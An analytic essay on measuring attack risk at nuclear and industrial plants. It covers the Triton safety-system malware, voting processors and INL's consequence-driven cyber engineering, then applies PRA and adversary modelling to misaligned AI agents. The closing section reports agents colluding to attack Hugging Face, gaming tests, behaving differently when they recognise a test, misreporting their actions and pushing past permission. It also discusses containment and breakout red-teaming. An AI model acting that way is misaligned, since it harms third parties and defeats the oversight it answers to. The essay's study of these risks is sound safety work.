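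The 2026 proposal partly addresses this problem. An owner who uses outside responders would need several layers of response, so that no single failure leaves the plant unable to stop the attackers. Engineers have long applied similar requirements to pumps and generators. The requirement protects against a single failure, such as a delayed police car or a closed road, but attackers can cause more than one, for example by closing two roads.

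### Joining a PRA to simulated attacks

A target-set analysis gives a yes-or-no answer to whether attackers can cause a large release. Analysts can get a more detailed answer by connecting a computer simulation of the attack to a PRA of the plant, an approach that Idaho National Laboratory has worked on for existing reactors. The simulation shows when each piece of equipment is lost, and the PRA then gives the probability that the remaining equipment and operators can keep the fuel cool.

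As an invented example, suppose an analyst simulates 1,000 attacks on a plant. The guards win 900 of them before the attackers complete a target set. A conventional security analysis counts the other 100 as failures, so the attackers' chance of success is 0.1. In 60 of those 100 cases, however, the guards retake the site early enough for operators to connect a portable pump, which they manage 80 percent of the time. The chance of a release is then

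0.04 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.052

or about half the original figure. If buying the pump costs less than hiring the guards who would give the same improvement, the owner should buy the pump.

This makes good use of PRA because the simulation supplies the pattern of damage, so the analyst does not have to assume that the attackers damaged equipment at random. But the 0.8 applies only when nobody is trying to stop the operators. If the attackers know about the portable pump, they may destroy it first, and the chance of a release goes back to 0.1. Running the same 1,000 attacks again with a pump added would make almost any pump look worthwhile, so the analyst should instead simulate attackers who have read the emergency plan and judge the pump by how much it helps against them.

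The result is still a risk conditional on an attack, because the simulation's random events, such as whether a shot hits, are not evidence of how often attacks will occur.

### What "risk-informed" means without a frequency

The NRC calls these rules risk-informed. Kaplan and Garrick define risk by asking what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The NRC answers the first question by choosing the attackers and the third by calculating the dose, but it leaves out how likely an attack is. "Consequence-based" would be a more accurate description, and the NRC used that term for the alternatives in one passage of its 2024 proposal.

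Attack frequency can cancel out of a comparison between reactors, as it did in the choice between sensors and guard training. In the earlier example, a large reactor's guards would lose to 28 percent of attacks. At a small reactor with no guards, every attack would succeed. If a successful attack on the small reactor does a thousandth as much harm, its risk is 0.001 / 0.28, or about 0.4 percent of the large reactor's, as long as both are attacked equally often. The lack of guards would have to attract about 280 times as many attacks to make the risks equal. But if the harm is a third as great, the small reactor is riskier even at the same attack rate. The case for removing guards is therefore very strong for some designs and weak for others, and regulators can tell which without knowing how often attacks happen.

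A fixed limit of 25 rem doesn't make that comparison, because it applies to a single person at a boundary and doesn't count the people beyond it. A reactor in a desert and one beside a factory with 2,000 workers could give the same dose at the fence, and both would pass. The second case is realistic because developers hope to put some of the smallest reactors close to the customers who need their heat and power.

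The limit does imply something about frequency, and the NRC could work out what. By a common rule of thumb, a dose of 25 rem raises a person's risk of eventually dying of cancer by about 1.25 percentage points. Under the safety goals of 1986, a plant should add no more than a tenth of one percent to its neighbours' risk of dying of cancer. That risk is about 2 in 1,000 a year for Americans in general, so the plant's share is about 2 in a million. The attack rate at which a person receiving the full 25 rem would reach this level is

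0.000002 / 0.0125 = 0.00016 a year

or about one successful attack in 6,000 years at that plant. This is a cautious comparison, because the goal applies to the average neighbour and most neighbours would receive much less than 25 rem. For a design that would release only 3 rem, the threshold is about one attack in 750 years.

The record at existing reactors can't show that attacks on an unguarded plant would happen less than once every 6,000 years. If companies built 500 reactors that only just met the limit, one attack per reactor every 6,000 years would mean an attack somewhere in the United States about every 12 years.

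## The Triton attack and cybersecurity that starts from consequences

Guards and fences do little to stop an attacker who can reach a plant's safety equipment through its computers. According to Hart Energy, intruders gained this kind of access in 2017 at a Saudi refinery that earlier reports had identified as the Petro Rabigh complex on the Red Sea.

A plant like this usually has two control systems. One runs the process from minute to minute, opening valves and adjusting temperatures. The other, called a safety instrumented system, halts the process only if it detects a dangerous condition such as excessive pressure. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) describes the safety system's purpose as preventing failures that could cause damage, injury or death. Fortune (2022) reported that the refinery's work involved sulfur, which can cause an explosion if not properly controlled.

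The intruders installed malware called Triton on the safety system. The malware was meant to let them make the system behave unsafely while appearing to work normally, according to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*. They could then have caused an accident, or waited for one, with the last automatic protection disabled. But the malware caused a fault, and the safety system shut the refinery down twice. Mandiant, a security company that investigated, judged with moderate confidence that the intruders had not intended a shutdown and were still developing the ability to do physical damage (The Washington Times, 2017).

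In March 2022 American prosecutors unsealed charges against a programmer at a research institute of the Russian defence ministry. No court has tested the charges. Prosecutors also allege that in 2018 the same group researched similar refineries in the United States and tried and failed to hack the company that owned them.

### Safety integrity levels and voting processors

Before the attack, an engineer would have judged a safety system like this one by its safety integrity level. An international standard defines four levels, and for a system that has to act less than once a year, each level sets a range for the average probability that the system fails when needed.

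| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Demands it must handle, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 9 in 10 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 99 in 100 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 999 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 9,999 in 10,000 |

If the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once in ten years, and the owner will accept an explosion once in 20,000 years, the safety system can fail on at most 1 demand in 2,000. That is a failure probability of 0.0005, so the owner needs a level 3 system.

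A single processor that fails 1 time in 100 is not good enough. Designers therefore often use three processors that run the same program, and the system does whatever at least two of them call for. It fails to shut the process down only if two or three processors fail together. If each fails independently with probability p,

P(system fails) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

which is about 0.0003 when p is 0.01. Voting also prevents needless shutdowns, because the other two processors outvote one that raises a false alarm. Shared faults make the result somewhat worse. If 2 percent of processor failures affect all three, the figure rises to about 0.0005. The sensors and valves add their own failures.

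The calculation accounts for processors breaking but not for someone changing the program they run. If an intruder loads the same harmful program onto all three processors and they all accept it, none will vote for a shutdown when one is needed. The probability of failure is then 1, and adding more processors with the same harmful program would not lower it.

Redundancy did play a part at the refinery. Mandiant traced the shutdown to a check that compared the program code between redundant units, according to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*. The code failed the check, so the controllers went to their safe state. This is a good argument for such checks, but it shows only that they can catch a faulty change. Intruders who learned from the mistake might have loaded a program that passed.

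Even rare intrusions would matter at level 3. Suppose intruders disable the owner's safety system c times a year on average, and each time nobody notices for a month. The system is then out of action for an extra c/12 of the time. The limit of 0.001 leaves room for another 0.0005, so c must be below 0.006, or less than one such intrusion in about 170 years. No owner has the data to show that intrusions are this rare. The calculation also assumes that the intruders don't cause the dangerous pressure themselves.

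### Working backward from the worst result

Idaho National Laboratory (INL), part of the US Department of Energy, has a method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE) that does not need a value for c. In an early outline, INL argued that engineers design control systems by analysing how parts fail, which does not prepare them for a part that somebody has made to do something it was never designed to do. INL also told companies to accept that an advanced attacker who targets them will get in.

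*CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) and its companion guides set out the method's four phases. Suppose the owner of the invented plant with two cooling trains has replaced the old controls on both pumps with identical programmable controllers, which engineers update from one maintenance computer.

**Choosing the intolerable consequence.** The team first bounds the intrusion by assuming that the attacker already has every password, understands the plant and can afford any equipment the attack requires. It then lists harmful events and scores the consequences of each, giving 0, 1, 3 or 5 points on several criteria and multiplying the points by weights that reflect the organisation's priorities. The table uses four of the six criteria in INL's example, with INL's weights: 3 for duration, 3 for how widely the attack spreads, 2 for safety and 1 for cost.

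| Event | Duration | Spread | Safety | Cost | Share of maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pump stops for an hour | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 13% |
| Both pumps stop but still work | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 42% |
| Both pumps are wrecked | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 82% |

With a threshold of, say, 60 percent, the team would go on to study only the wrecked pumps.

The team should consider accidents as well as attacks when it draws up the list. INL's scoring example is a new power plant that lost its control system in a power interruption. Neither backup oil pump started, and the steam turbine lost its lubricating oil as it slowed down. The damage and lost income came to $42 million. An attacker could try to cause the same kind of accident, which resembles what happened at Doel 4.

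The scores need careful interpretation because a serious event can get a low total. With all six of INL's example criteria, an event that killed a worker but scored zero on the other five would get only 14 percent, well below most thresholds. Freeman and colleagues tell organisations to change the weights to suit their priorities. A team could also decide that some consequences are intolerable whatever their total score.

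The team maps everything that could affect the two pumps, including the controllers, the maintenance computer, the contractor who services it and the supplier who sends software updates. It looks for "unverified trust", meaning places where the plant relies on something that nobody checks. In the invented plant, the obvious example is the maintenance computer, because both trains accept its instructions. The owner bought two trains so that a single failure could not stop the cooling, but an attacker who controlled this computer could tamper with both.

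The finished map would be very useful to an attacker, so INL wants the team to agree on how to protect it before collecting any documents.

The team now reasons as an attacker would and works out how to wreck both pumps. An attacker could close the valves and keep the pumps running, so that they overheat with no water passing through them, while the control room displays show normal flow. Just stopping the pumps would not be enough, because operators could restart them. The team also lists what the attacker would need to know, such as how long the pumps survive without water, and where that information is kept. The owner can then restrict access to it and watch for people who try to obtain it.

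Idaho National Laboratory (INL) distinguishes protections, which make the result impossible to cause through computers, from mitigations, which make an attack harder to carry out or easier to notice or recover from. In its simplest example of a protection, a computer controls a storage tank's pump, but a float switch in the tank cuts the pump's power when the liquid gets too high. An intruder can send the pump any command and still can't overfill the tank. INL's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* calls changes that limit or remove the consequences in this way "deterministic mitigations".

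The owner of the cooling system could wire a heat-sensitive switch to each pump's power supply, but the switch might also stop a healthy pump during an emergency. If that happened 1 time in 1,000, each train's chance of failure would rise from 0.010 to 0.011, and the core damage frequency from accidents would rise by about a fifth (0.1 × 0.011² = 0.000012 a year). A better choice is a small bypass pipe with a fixed opening and no valve, so that some water always flows through the pump. The pipe slightly reduces pumping capacity, but no software can close it. The owner could also add a hand switch beside each pump so that operators can run it without the controllers.

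A physical limit also makes part of the problem measurable again. If tests show that the float switch sticks 1 time in 100, an intruder who can attack only through the computers has about a 1 in 100 chance of overfilling the tank. His skill doesn't change that figure, and trying again the next day hardly helps, because a switch that worked yesterday will probably work today. The figure doesn't apply to an insider who can reach the tank and disable the switch by hand.

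### How thin the evidence is

INL began the project in 2016 with $300,000 of its own research money and first tried the method with the utility Florida Power and Light. *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025), an article for the laboratory's website, says the trial was a success and fundamentally changed how the company ran its digital systems. By 2025 INL had carried out more than 35 engagements with utilities and military installations, and the programme had received over $40 million in federal funding since 2018. In one engagement, a team examined thousands of miles of gas pipeline and narrowed the serious threat to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices.

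The pipeline case is reasonable evidence that the method helps a company decide where to look, but not that the company is now harder to sabotage. The product description in R&D World's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering* reports that pilot studies with a large utility and a national security platform showed the method to be "transformationally effective", but gives no figures. These accounts come from the developers or their employer.

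INL later asked MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, how to measure the benefits of cyber-informed engineering, the broader approach to which CCE belongs. In *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE) Benefits Quantification*, Rebori-Carretero, Graham and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that this is difficult. Victims of attacks rarely publish detailed losses, and it is hard to find two similar companies to compare, only one of which has adopted the approach. This admission is more convincing because one of the team, Sarah Freeman, had helped to write INL's guides to CCE.

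Waiting for results would not soon show whether the method works. If all 35 engagements were with different organisations, and each organisation had since operated for five years, their combined record would cover 175 years. If serious sabotage strikes such an organisation once in 1,000 years on average, there is an 84 percent chance of seeing none in that record even if the method does nothing.

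The organisations are also unusual. Idaho National Laboratory's *Tier 1 Engagement Expectations* (2021) reserves the laboratory's top-level engagements for organisations whose services are highly critical to national security. A small water company without the laboratory's help or engineers to spare might do much worse.

### Cybersecurity rules at nuclear plants

Hackers have breached the business network of the company that runs the Wolf Creek nuclear plant in Kansas. The US Department of Justice alleges that they were officers of Russia's security service, the FSB, and that the breach was part of a campaign between 2014 and 2017. The computers they reached were not directly connected to the equipment that controls the plant. Prosecutors think the broader aim was to be able to disrupt energy systems whenever Russia chose.

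Since 2009, section 73.54 of the NRC's regulations has required power plants to have a cybersecurity programme that protects digital systems associated with safety, security and emergency preparedness. Owners list their "critical digital assets", which can number in the hundreds or thousands, and apply security controls to them, such as limits on who can log in. A complete list is useful because owners can't protect devices they don't know about. But it doesn't show which combinations of compromised devices could stop the cooling, and a team that spends its time documenting minor equipment has less time for the maintenance computer.

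The rule requires protection against cyberattacks up to the design basis threat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's June 2026 proposal describes that threat as focused on people who do not work for a state. Prosecutors have charged Russian government employees over Triton and Wolf Creek. A plant could therefore meet the rule without having planned for the kind of attacker alleged in those charges. INL, by contrast, designed CCE with the most capable and best-funded attackers in mind.

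Part 53, the licensing rules for new reactors, includes a different cybersecurity section, 73.110, which bases the effort required on the possible consequences of an attack. In the NRC's draft, the owner had to consider whether a cyberattack could lead to a release above the dose reference values or disable the digital equipment used for physical security.

The 2026 proposal would also let applicants under the older licensing rules choose section 73.110. It would change the guidance for section 73.54, cutting about 19 percent of the controls to focus on safety and security rather than general "cybersecurity hygiene", and crediting owners for good practices they already follow. This is sensible, though INL's early outline credits basic hygiene with repelling untargeted attacks. Ordinary malware may not cause a release, but it can still occupy the people who are supposed to notice a serious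 intruder.

The NRC also wants to drop its separate requirement to report cyberattacks, because no plant has ever made a report under it. Owners have instead reported incidents under the general rules for safety and security events, which would become the only way to report them.

### Methods that keep the fault tree

Unlike INL's method, HAZCADS (Hazards and Consequences Analysis for Digital Systems) uses the PRA that a nuclear plant already has. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, developed it.

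The analyst first lists each command a control system can give and asks when it would be unsafe. A command can be dangerous if the system gives it at the wrong time, fails to give it, or continues it for too long. For example, stopping the pump is harmless during maintenance but dangerous after the grid fails. This step comes from systems-theoretic process analysis, a technique developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It applies equally to programming mistakes and intrusions, because the fuel overheats whichever one stops the pump.

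The analyst then adds the unsafe commands to the plant's fault trees and recalculates the risk as if each were certain to happen. In the invented plant, a false stop command to train A raises the core damage frequency a hundredfold, from 0.00001 to 0.001 a year (0.1 × 1 × 0.01). A false command to both trains from the maintenance computer raises it ten-thousandfold, to 0.1 a year. The owner can see which computer to protect first without estimating how often anyone attacks it.

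This ranking can understate the importance of identical devices if the analyst tests them one at a time. The controllers for trains A and B each look a hundred times less important than the maintenance computer, but an intruder who can get into one can probably get into the other, so the analyst has to test them together. A nuclear PRA also stops at core damage or a release, so it would miss an attack that only wrecked a turbine. CCE can include that loss, but scores it by judgement.

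Chemical companies have a simpler check. In a layers of protection analysis, one of the methods that Rebori-Carretero and colleagues evaluated, engineers multiply the failure probabilities of independent safeguards. Suppose a vessel has ordinary controls that fail 1 time in 10, an alarm that operators miss 1 time in 10, a safety system that fails 1 time in 1,000 and a mechanical relief valve that fails 1 time in 100. The chance that all four fail is 1 in 10 million. An analyst worried about intruders can cross out every layer that relies on a computer, including the alarm, because operators see it on a screen. That leaves only the relief valve, so the chance that the protection fails becomes 1 in 100.

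### When to stop spending

The NRC objected to environmental reviews of terrorism on the grounds that assuming an attack makes almost any safeguard look worth buying. The same objection can be made against CCE. A company also has expenses unrelated to security. Rebori-Carretero and colleagues concede that nobody can calculate the return on a safeguard against an unknown attack.

CCE ignores likelihood only at the start, which partly answers this objection. By the final phase, INL's guide suggests considering how hard each attack would be and whether anyone has used the same techniques before, both of which bear on what an attacker would try first. It also calls for a thorough cost-benefit analysis before the company changes anything. INL describes the method as triage, and it is meant to replace an endless effort to fix software vulnerabilities. Researchers disclosed 26,447 of them in 2023,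 and no company can fix them all.

Physical limits also come with a rule for when to stop adding them, because each additional one is worth buying only at a much higher attack rate. Suppose overfilling the tank would cost $200 million, and a float switch costs $20,000 and lasts 20 years. The switch is worth buying if an intruder would otherwise overfill the tank more than once in 200,000 years. A second switch matters only if the first sticks, which happens 1 time in 100, so it is worth buying only if there is more than one attack in 2,000 years. A third is worth buying only if there is more than one in 20 years.

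| Safeguard | Worth buying if attacks are more frequent than |
|---|---|
| First float switch | Once in 200,000 years |
| Second float switch | Once in 2,000 years |
| Third float switch | Once in 20 years |

Even without a precise estimate of the attack rate, most managers would buy the first switch and refuse the third, so only the second would be open to debate. The thresholds rest on the assumption that the switches stick independently.

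The same reasoning doesn't work for a second firewall. An intruder who has beaten the first may know how to beat the second, and no test can measure the probability that he will. For safeguards like this, the company has to fall back on a budget or a fixed standard. The NRC's commissioners decided in 2016 that nobody should apply its security rules with a "zero risk" mentality, but they did not say how much risk should remain.

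## Whether to treat misaligned AI as a random hazard or an adversary

The safety system at the Saudi refinery behaved in ways its designers had not planned only after intruders broke in. An AI system can go wrong without an intruder if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Misalignment matters most when the system works as an agent, running programs or using the internet to carry out a task of many steps on its own.

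Two incidents in July 2026 gave analysts cases to count. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. During tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), another agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). A project maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

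Like human adversaries, these agents adapted by trying one route after another, but their goal was to pass their tests, and any harm was a by-product. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". The nearest human parallel is probably the employee at Ignalina who allegedly planted a virus to earn a reward. Such an agent is no easier to stop than a saboteur, but it may be easier to predict, because it breaks the rules when a task gives it a reason to.

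An analyst could estimate how often a misaligned AI system fails, as they would for a pump. A security planner would assume the system is a capable attacker and build defences to match. A developer might reject both comparisons, because the people defending against an AI system also built it and can retrain it.

### Adapting PRA to AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes the first approach. Assessors list the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its connections to the outside world and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if it were as strong as it plausibly could be and nothing else changed. They then trace the path from the system to the harm, estimate likelihood and severity, and combine the results in a report card.

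Wisakanto and colleagues keep Kaplan and Garrick's three questions but give up most of the fault tree. Unlike a power grid, a modern AI model doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates, and its developers keep changing it. They add that the system can discover ways to fail that nobody put in the tree. They therefore ask for order-of-magnitude estimates instead of exact probabilities, and prefer to cover many risks roughly rather than a few precisely.

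Such broad estimates are honest, but multiplying them produces an even broader one. If a harmful scenario requires three steps, and the assessor puts the probability of each between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the probability of the whole scenario is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. That range may be enough to rank the scenario against others, but not to show whether the system meets a limit of, say, 1 in 100,000.

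Some industries do set numerical limits. Wisakanto and colleagues cite aviation, where a catastrophic failure must be less likely than one in a billion per flight hour, and criticise AI companies' safety policies for lacking quantifiable thresholds. An AI developer would have to test the whole system to show that it met a threshold. To be 95 percent sure that the system misbehaves in fewer than 1 run in a million, it would need about 3 million runs without any misbehaviour. That may be practical for short tasks, whereas the 20,000 reactor-years without a successful attack took about seventy years to collect. However, the result would apply only to runs like those tested.

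### What 10 runs in 122 measure

AISI ran 122 tests in which seven models were given a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In 10 of the runs (8 percent), an agent took unsanctioned action on the real internet against people or organisations. If the runs were independent trials of one process, the true rate could be from about 4 to 15 percent.

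AISI's counts also allow a breakdown by model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, from Anthropic | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 8 percent figure therefore depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. If AISI had tested only Mythos 5, the figure would have been 21 percent.

The conditions were also unusual. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see what the models could do. It hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks tasks like this push models towards breaking rules, but some agents broke rules even with the correct instructions.

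The formula for "error-forcing contexts" in human reliability analysis works here as well. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 20 percent of runs where the task looks impossible and in 1 percent of other runs. In a test where 40 percent of tasks look impossible, the overall rate is

0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.086

or about 9 percent. In an office where only 1 task in 100 looks impossible, the same model would break the rules in about 1.2 percent of runs. An office with 100,000 runs a day would still have about 1,200 cases a day.

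Longer tasks also give an agent more opportunities to break a rule. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so at each step, it will break a rule in about 8 percent of 80-step tasks and 63 percent of 1,000-step tasks. In July 2026 OpenAI wrote that an evaluation should match the mix and length of runs in real use, which AISI's challenge was not meant to do.

The hardest problem is that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed the situation was fictional. Suppose two models each judge 80 percent of their test runs to be fictional. The first breaks the rules in 10 percent of those runs and never in runs it judges to be real. The second breaks the rules only in runs it judges to be real, and does so in 40 percent of them. Both models would break the rules in 8 percent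 of all test runs. In ordinary use, where they would judge nearly every run to be real, the first model's rate would be close to zero and the second's close to 40 percent.

Repeating the same test a million times would not distinguish a random hazard from an adversary. A pump that fails in 8 percent of realistic tests will fail in roughly 8 percent of emergencies, because it behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it.

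The runs weren't fully independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. According to AISI, the 19 unsanctioned actions in these runs came mainly from one sustained effort by a single agent. The ten runs are therefore weaker evidence about the rate than ten separate failures would be, and even the range of 4 to 15 percent is too narrow. AISI doesn't claim to know how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. Its results show that the behaviour can happen, which is enough reason for an analyst to consider the scenario but not enough to assign it a frequency.

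### How far copies fail together

An AI company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so it needs to know whether they are likely to fail one at a time or all together. The best evidence comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining the attack on Hugging Face.

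OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board OpenAI hadn't authorised, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The share of agents that joined depends on which agents one counts. The 700 that joined were 58 percent of the 1,200 agents on the message board. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active there at the height of the attack joined. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents in total, the 700 were 3.5 percent of them.

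The average rate of misbehavior doesn't show how many copies of a model will misbehave at once. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of misbehaving on a given day. If they fail independently, the company can expect about one case a day and will almost never see hundreds. If they always fail together, the average is still one case a day, but all 1,000 copies misbehave on about one day in 1,000 and none do on the other days. A security team that can handle five cases a day would cope well with the independent failures but would be overwhelmed when every copy failed together.

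The attack on Hugging Face was much closer to the second. But the agents had at least three things in common, and the 90 percent doesn't show how much each contributed. They mostly had the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. Many also had the same provocation, because an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs in the test couldn't be broken into by the permitted method. They were also in contact, so they could persuade one another and assign work. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

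AISI's runs of Mythos 5 are a better guide to how copies behave when they have less contact. All 43 runs used the same model, and it stayed within the rules in 34. So identical weights don't always make copies fail together, though the challenge and instructions varied between runs. In the beta-factor model from Browns Ferry, β is above 0 and below 1, and it probably rises sharply once the copies can communicate.

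If a company uses one copy of a model to check another's work, the two may fail together, like a plant worker and a checker with the same habits. Wijk and colleagues faced a related problem. They had far too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out.

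### Assuming a capable adversary

A developer who can't estimate a rate may still have a way to argue that a system is safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers of the most advanced models should also be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

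In a safety case based on bounded capability, the developer measures what the model can do, assumes it will try to do harm, and shows that it would fail or that the harm would be small. The developer doesn't need to estimate how often the model will try. A plant owner reasons the same way from the design basis threat, but relies on the regulator's assumptions about attackers rather than measurements of their capabilities.

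AISI moved towards this approach after its incident. It now advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to act beyond its task, and to limit in advance what the model could do. In AISI's view, good containment should hold even if the model tests its boundaries.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a similar approach to training. The company says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out. These exercises resemble the mock attacks at nuclear plants, with the advantage that the attacker is a real example of what the defence has to stop. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the models found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed them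 before it resumed training on 1 October. It had paused training when a research model gained limited internet access in September.

Passing such an exercise is still weak evidence that the defence is complete. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

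Wisakanto and colleagues identify a more basic weakness, which is that a test sets a lower bound on what a model can do when the argument requires an upper bound. A model that fails a task may be incapable of it, or the testers may not have found how to elicit the ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes evaluations that developers design to draw out a model's full capabilities. These bring the lower bound closer to the model's actual limit but don't establish that limit. Wisakanto and colleagues also warn that assessors may choose a convenient context that is narrower than real use, and that a safety case can fail if one claim in it is wrong.

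### How AI systems differ from human attackers

| | Human attackers | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | Nobody can repeat a real attack | Developers can repeat a test thousands of times |
| Capability | Planners infer it from past attacks and intelligence | Developers can measure at least part of it |
| Similarity | Each recruit is different | Copies share the same weights |
| Change | Usually over months or years | A new version can follow within weeks |
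| Assumed limit | Regulators may keep it for years | The next version may exceed it |

Most of these differences help the defender, but frequent new versions take back some of the benefit of repeatable trials. Suppose a million clean runs have convinced a developer that a model misbehaves about once in a million runs. The developer then releases a new version and is 90 percent sure that it behaves like the old one, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it misbehaves once in 1,000 runs. The expected rate is

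0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the old rate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the new version is different. The giant earthquake dominated the tsunami estimate in the same way, even when experts thought it unlikely.

New versions are sometimes worse than their predecessors. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, less than a month after its predecessor came out. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the new model was less honest about what it had done and more inclined to push ahead without the user's permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI found this in internal testing and could decline to release the model, an option that nobody has with a terrorist group.

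A limit can also go out of date without anyone noticing. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable when it tested earlier models, and it acknowledges that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The NRC can keep a design basis threat for years because the size of terrorist cells changes slowly. An AI safety case based on measured capability would need a new measurement for each version, and probably during training too.

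### Defenders who can retrain the system

It may be possible to go back through an AI system's training to find out why it became misaligned, which nobody can do with a terrorist's life. According to The Decoder, after the Hugging Face attack METR proposed that independent investigators ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned changes would deal with its causes. METR also wanted to know whether the agents had deceived people or colluded, so it wasn't rejecting the comparison with an adversary. But its questions about training make sense only for a system that its defenders have made. In asking them, METR treated misalignment more like a manufacturing defect, which an engineer can trace and remove.

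Some evidence suggests that this works. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after several incidents, turned the failures it had observed into tests, and worked to improve the model's results on them. It reported that better results led to safer behaviour in real use. Checking real use is important because a developer can train a model to pass a test without changing how it behaves elsewhere. However, OpenAI was judging its own work, and confirmation by independent investigators would make the claim more convincing.

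Other evidence is less encouraging. Wijk and colleagues note that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, two months before the attack. Being able to inspect and retrain a system helps only if somebody notices the problem in time. Even then, researchers can read every weight in a model and still not know why it acted as it did. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, so its report doesn't show whether OpenAI could have traced the cause.

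Retraining also produces a new version, which brings new uncertainty. A developer who has found and removed one cause still needs some protection against causes nobody has found, and assuming a capable adversary remains useful for that.

### Limits on the consequences

The float switch on a storage tank has fairly direct counterparts in AI. If a training system has no working connection to the internet, a model inside it can't contact anyone outside, whatever it does. A company can also limit what a deployed agent can reach, much as plants limit an insider's access and authority.

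Suppose a company uses 1,000 copies of an agent to pay invoices, and its bank limits each copy to spending $10,000 a day. One misbehaving copy can then lose at most $10,000 a day, but if all the copies misbehave together, they can lose $10 million. A daily limit of $50,000 on the whole account would cap the loss at that amount however many copies misbehaved. The agents must not be able to change this limit. If the bank enforces it, they can't change it unless they can also tamper with the bank.

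The NRC can calculate a dose from a reactor's stock of radioactive material, but nothing comparable limits the harm a general-purpose model might do. The harm from the malicious code in AISI's incident would have depended on how many people installed the software, which nobody at AISI controlled. AISI also found that several attempts failed only narrowly, because people were vigilant and not because a technical barrier stopped them.

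Wisakanto and colleagues expect the most serious harms to spread and grow through economies, political systems and the natural world, where it is hard to say what the worst case would be. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its capabilities far exceeded what people can understand, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A developer can defend a claim like "these agents cannot lose more than $50,000 a day", but a claim that a model cannot cause a catastrophe would need an agreed worst case, which does not exist.

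### What developers do now

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

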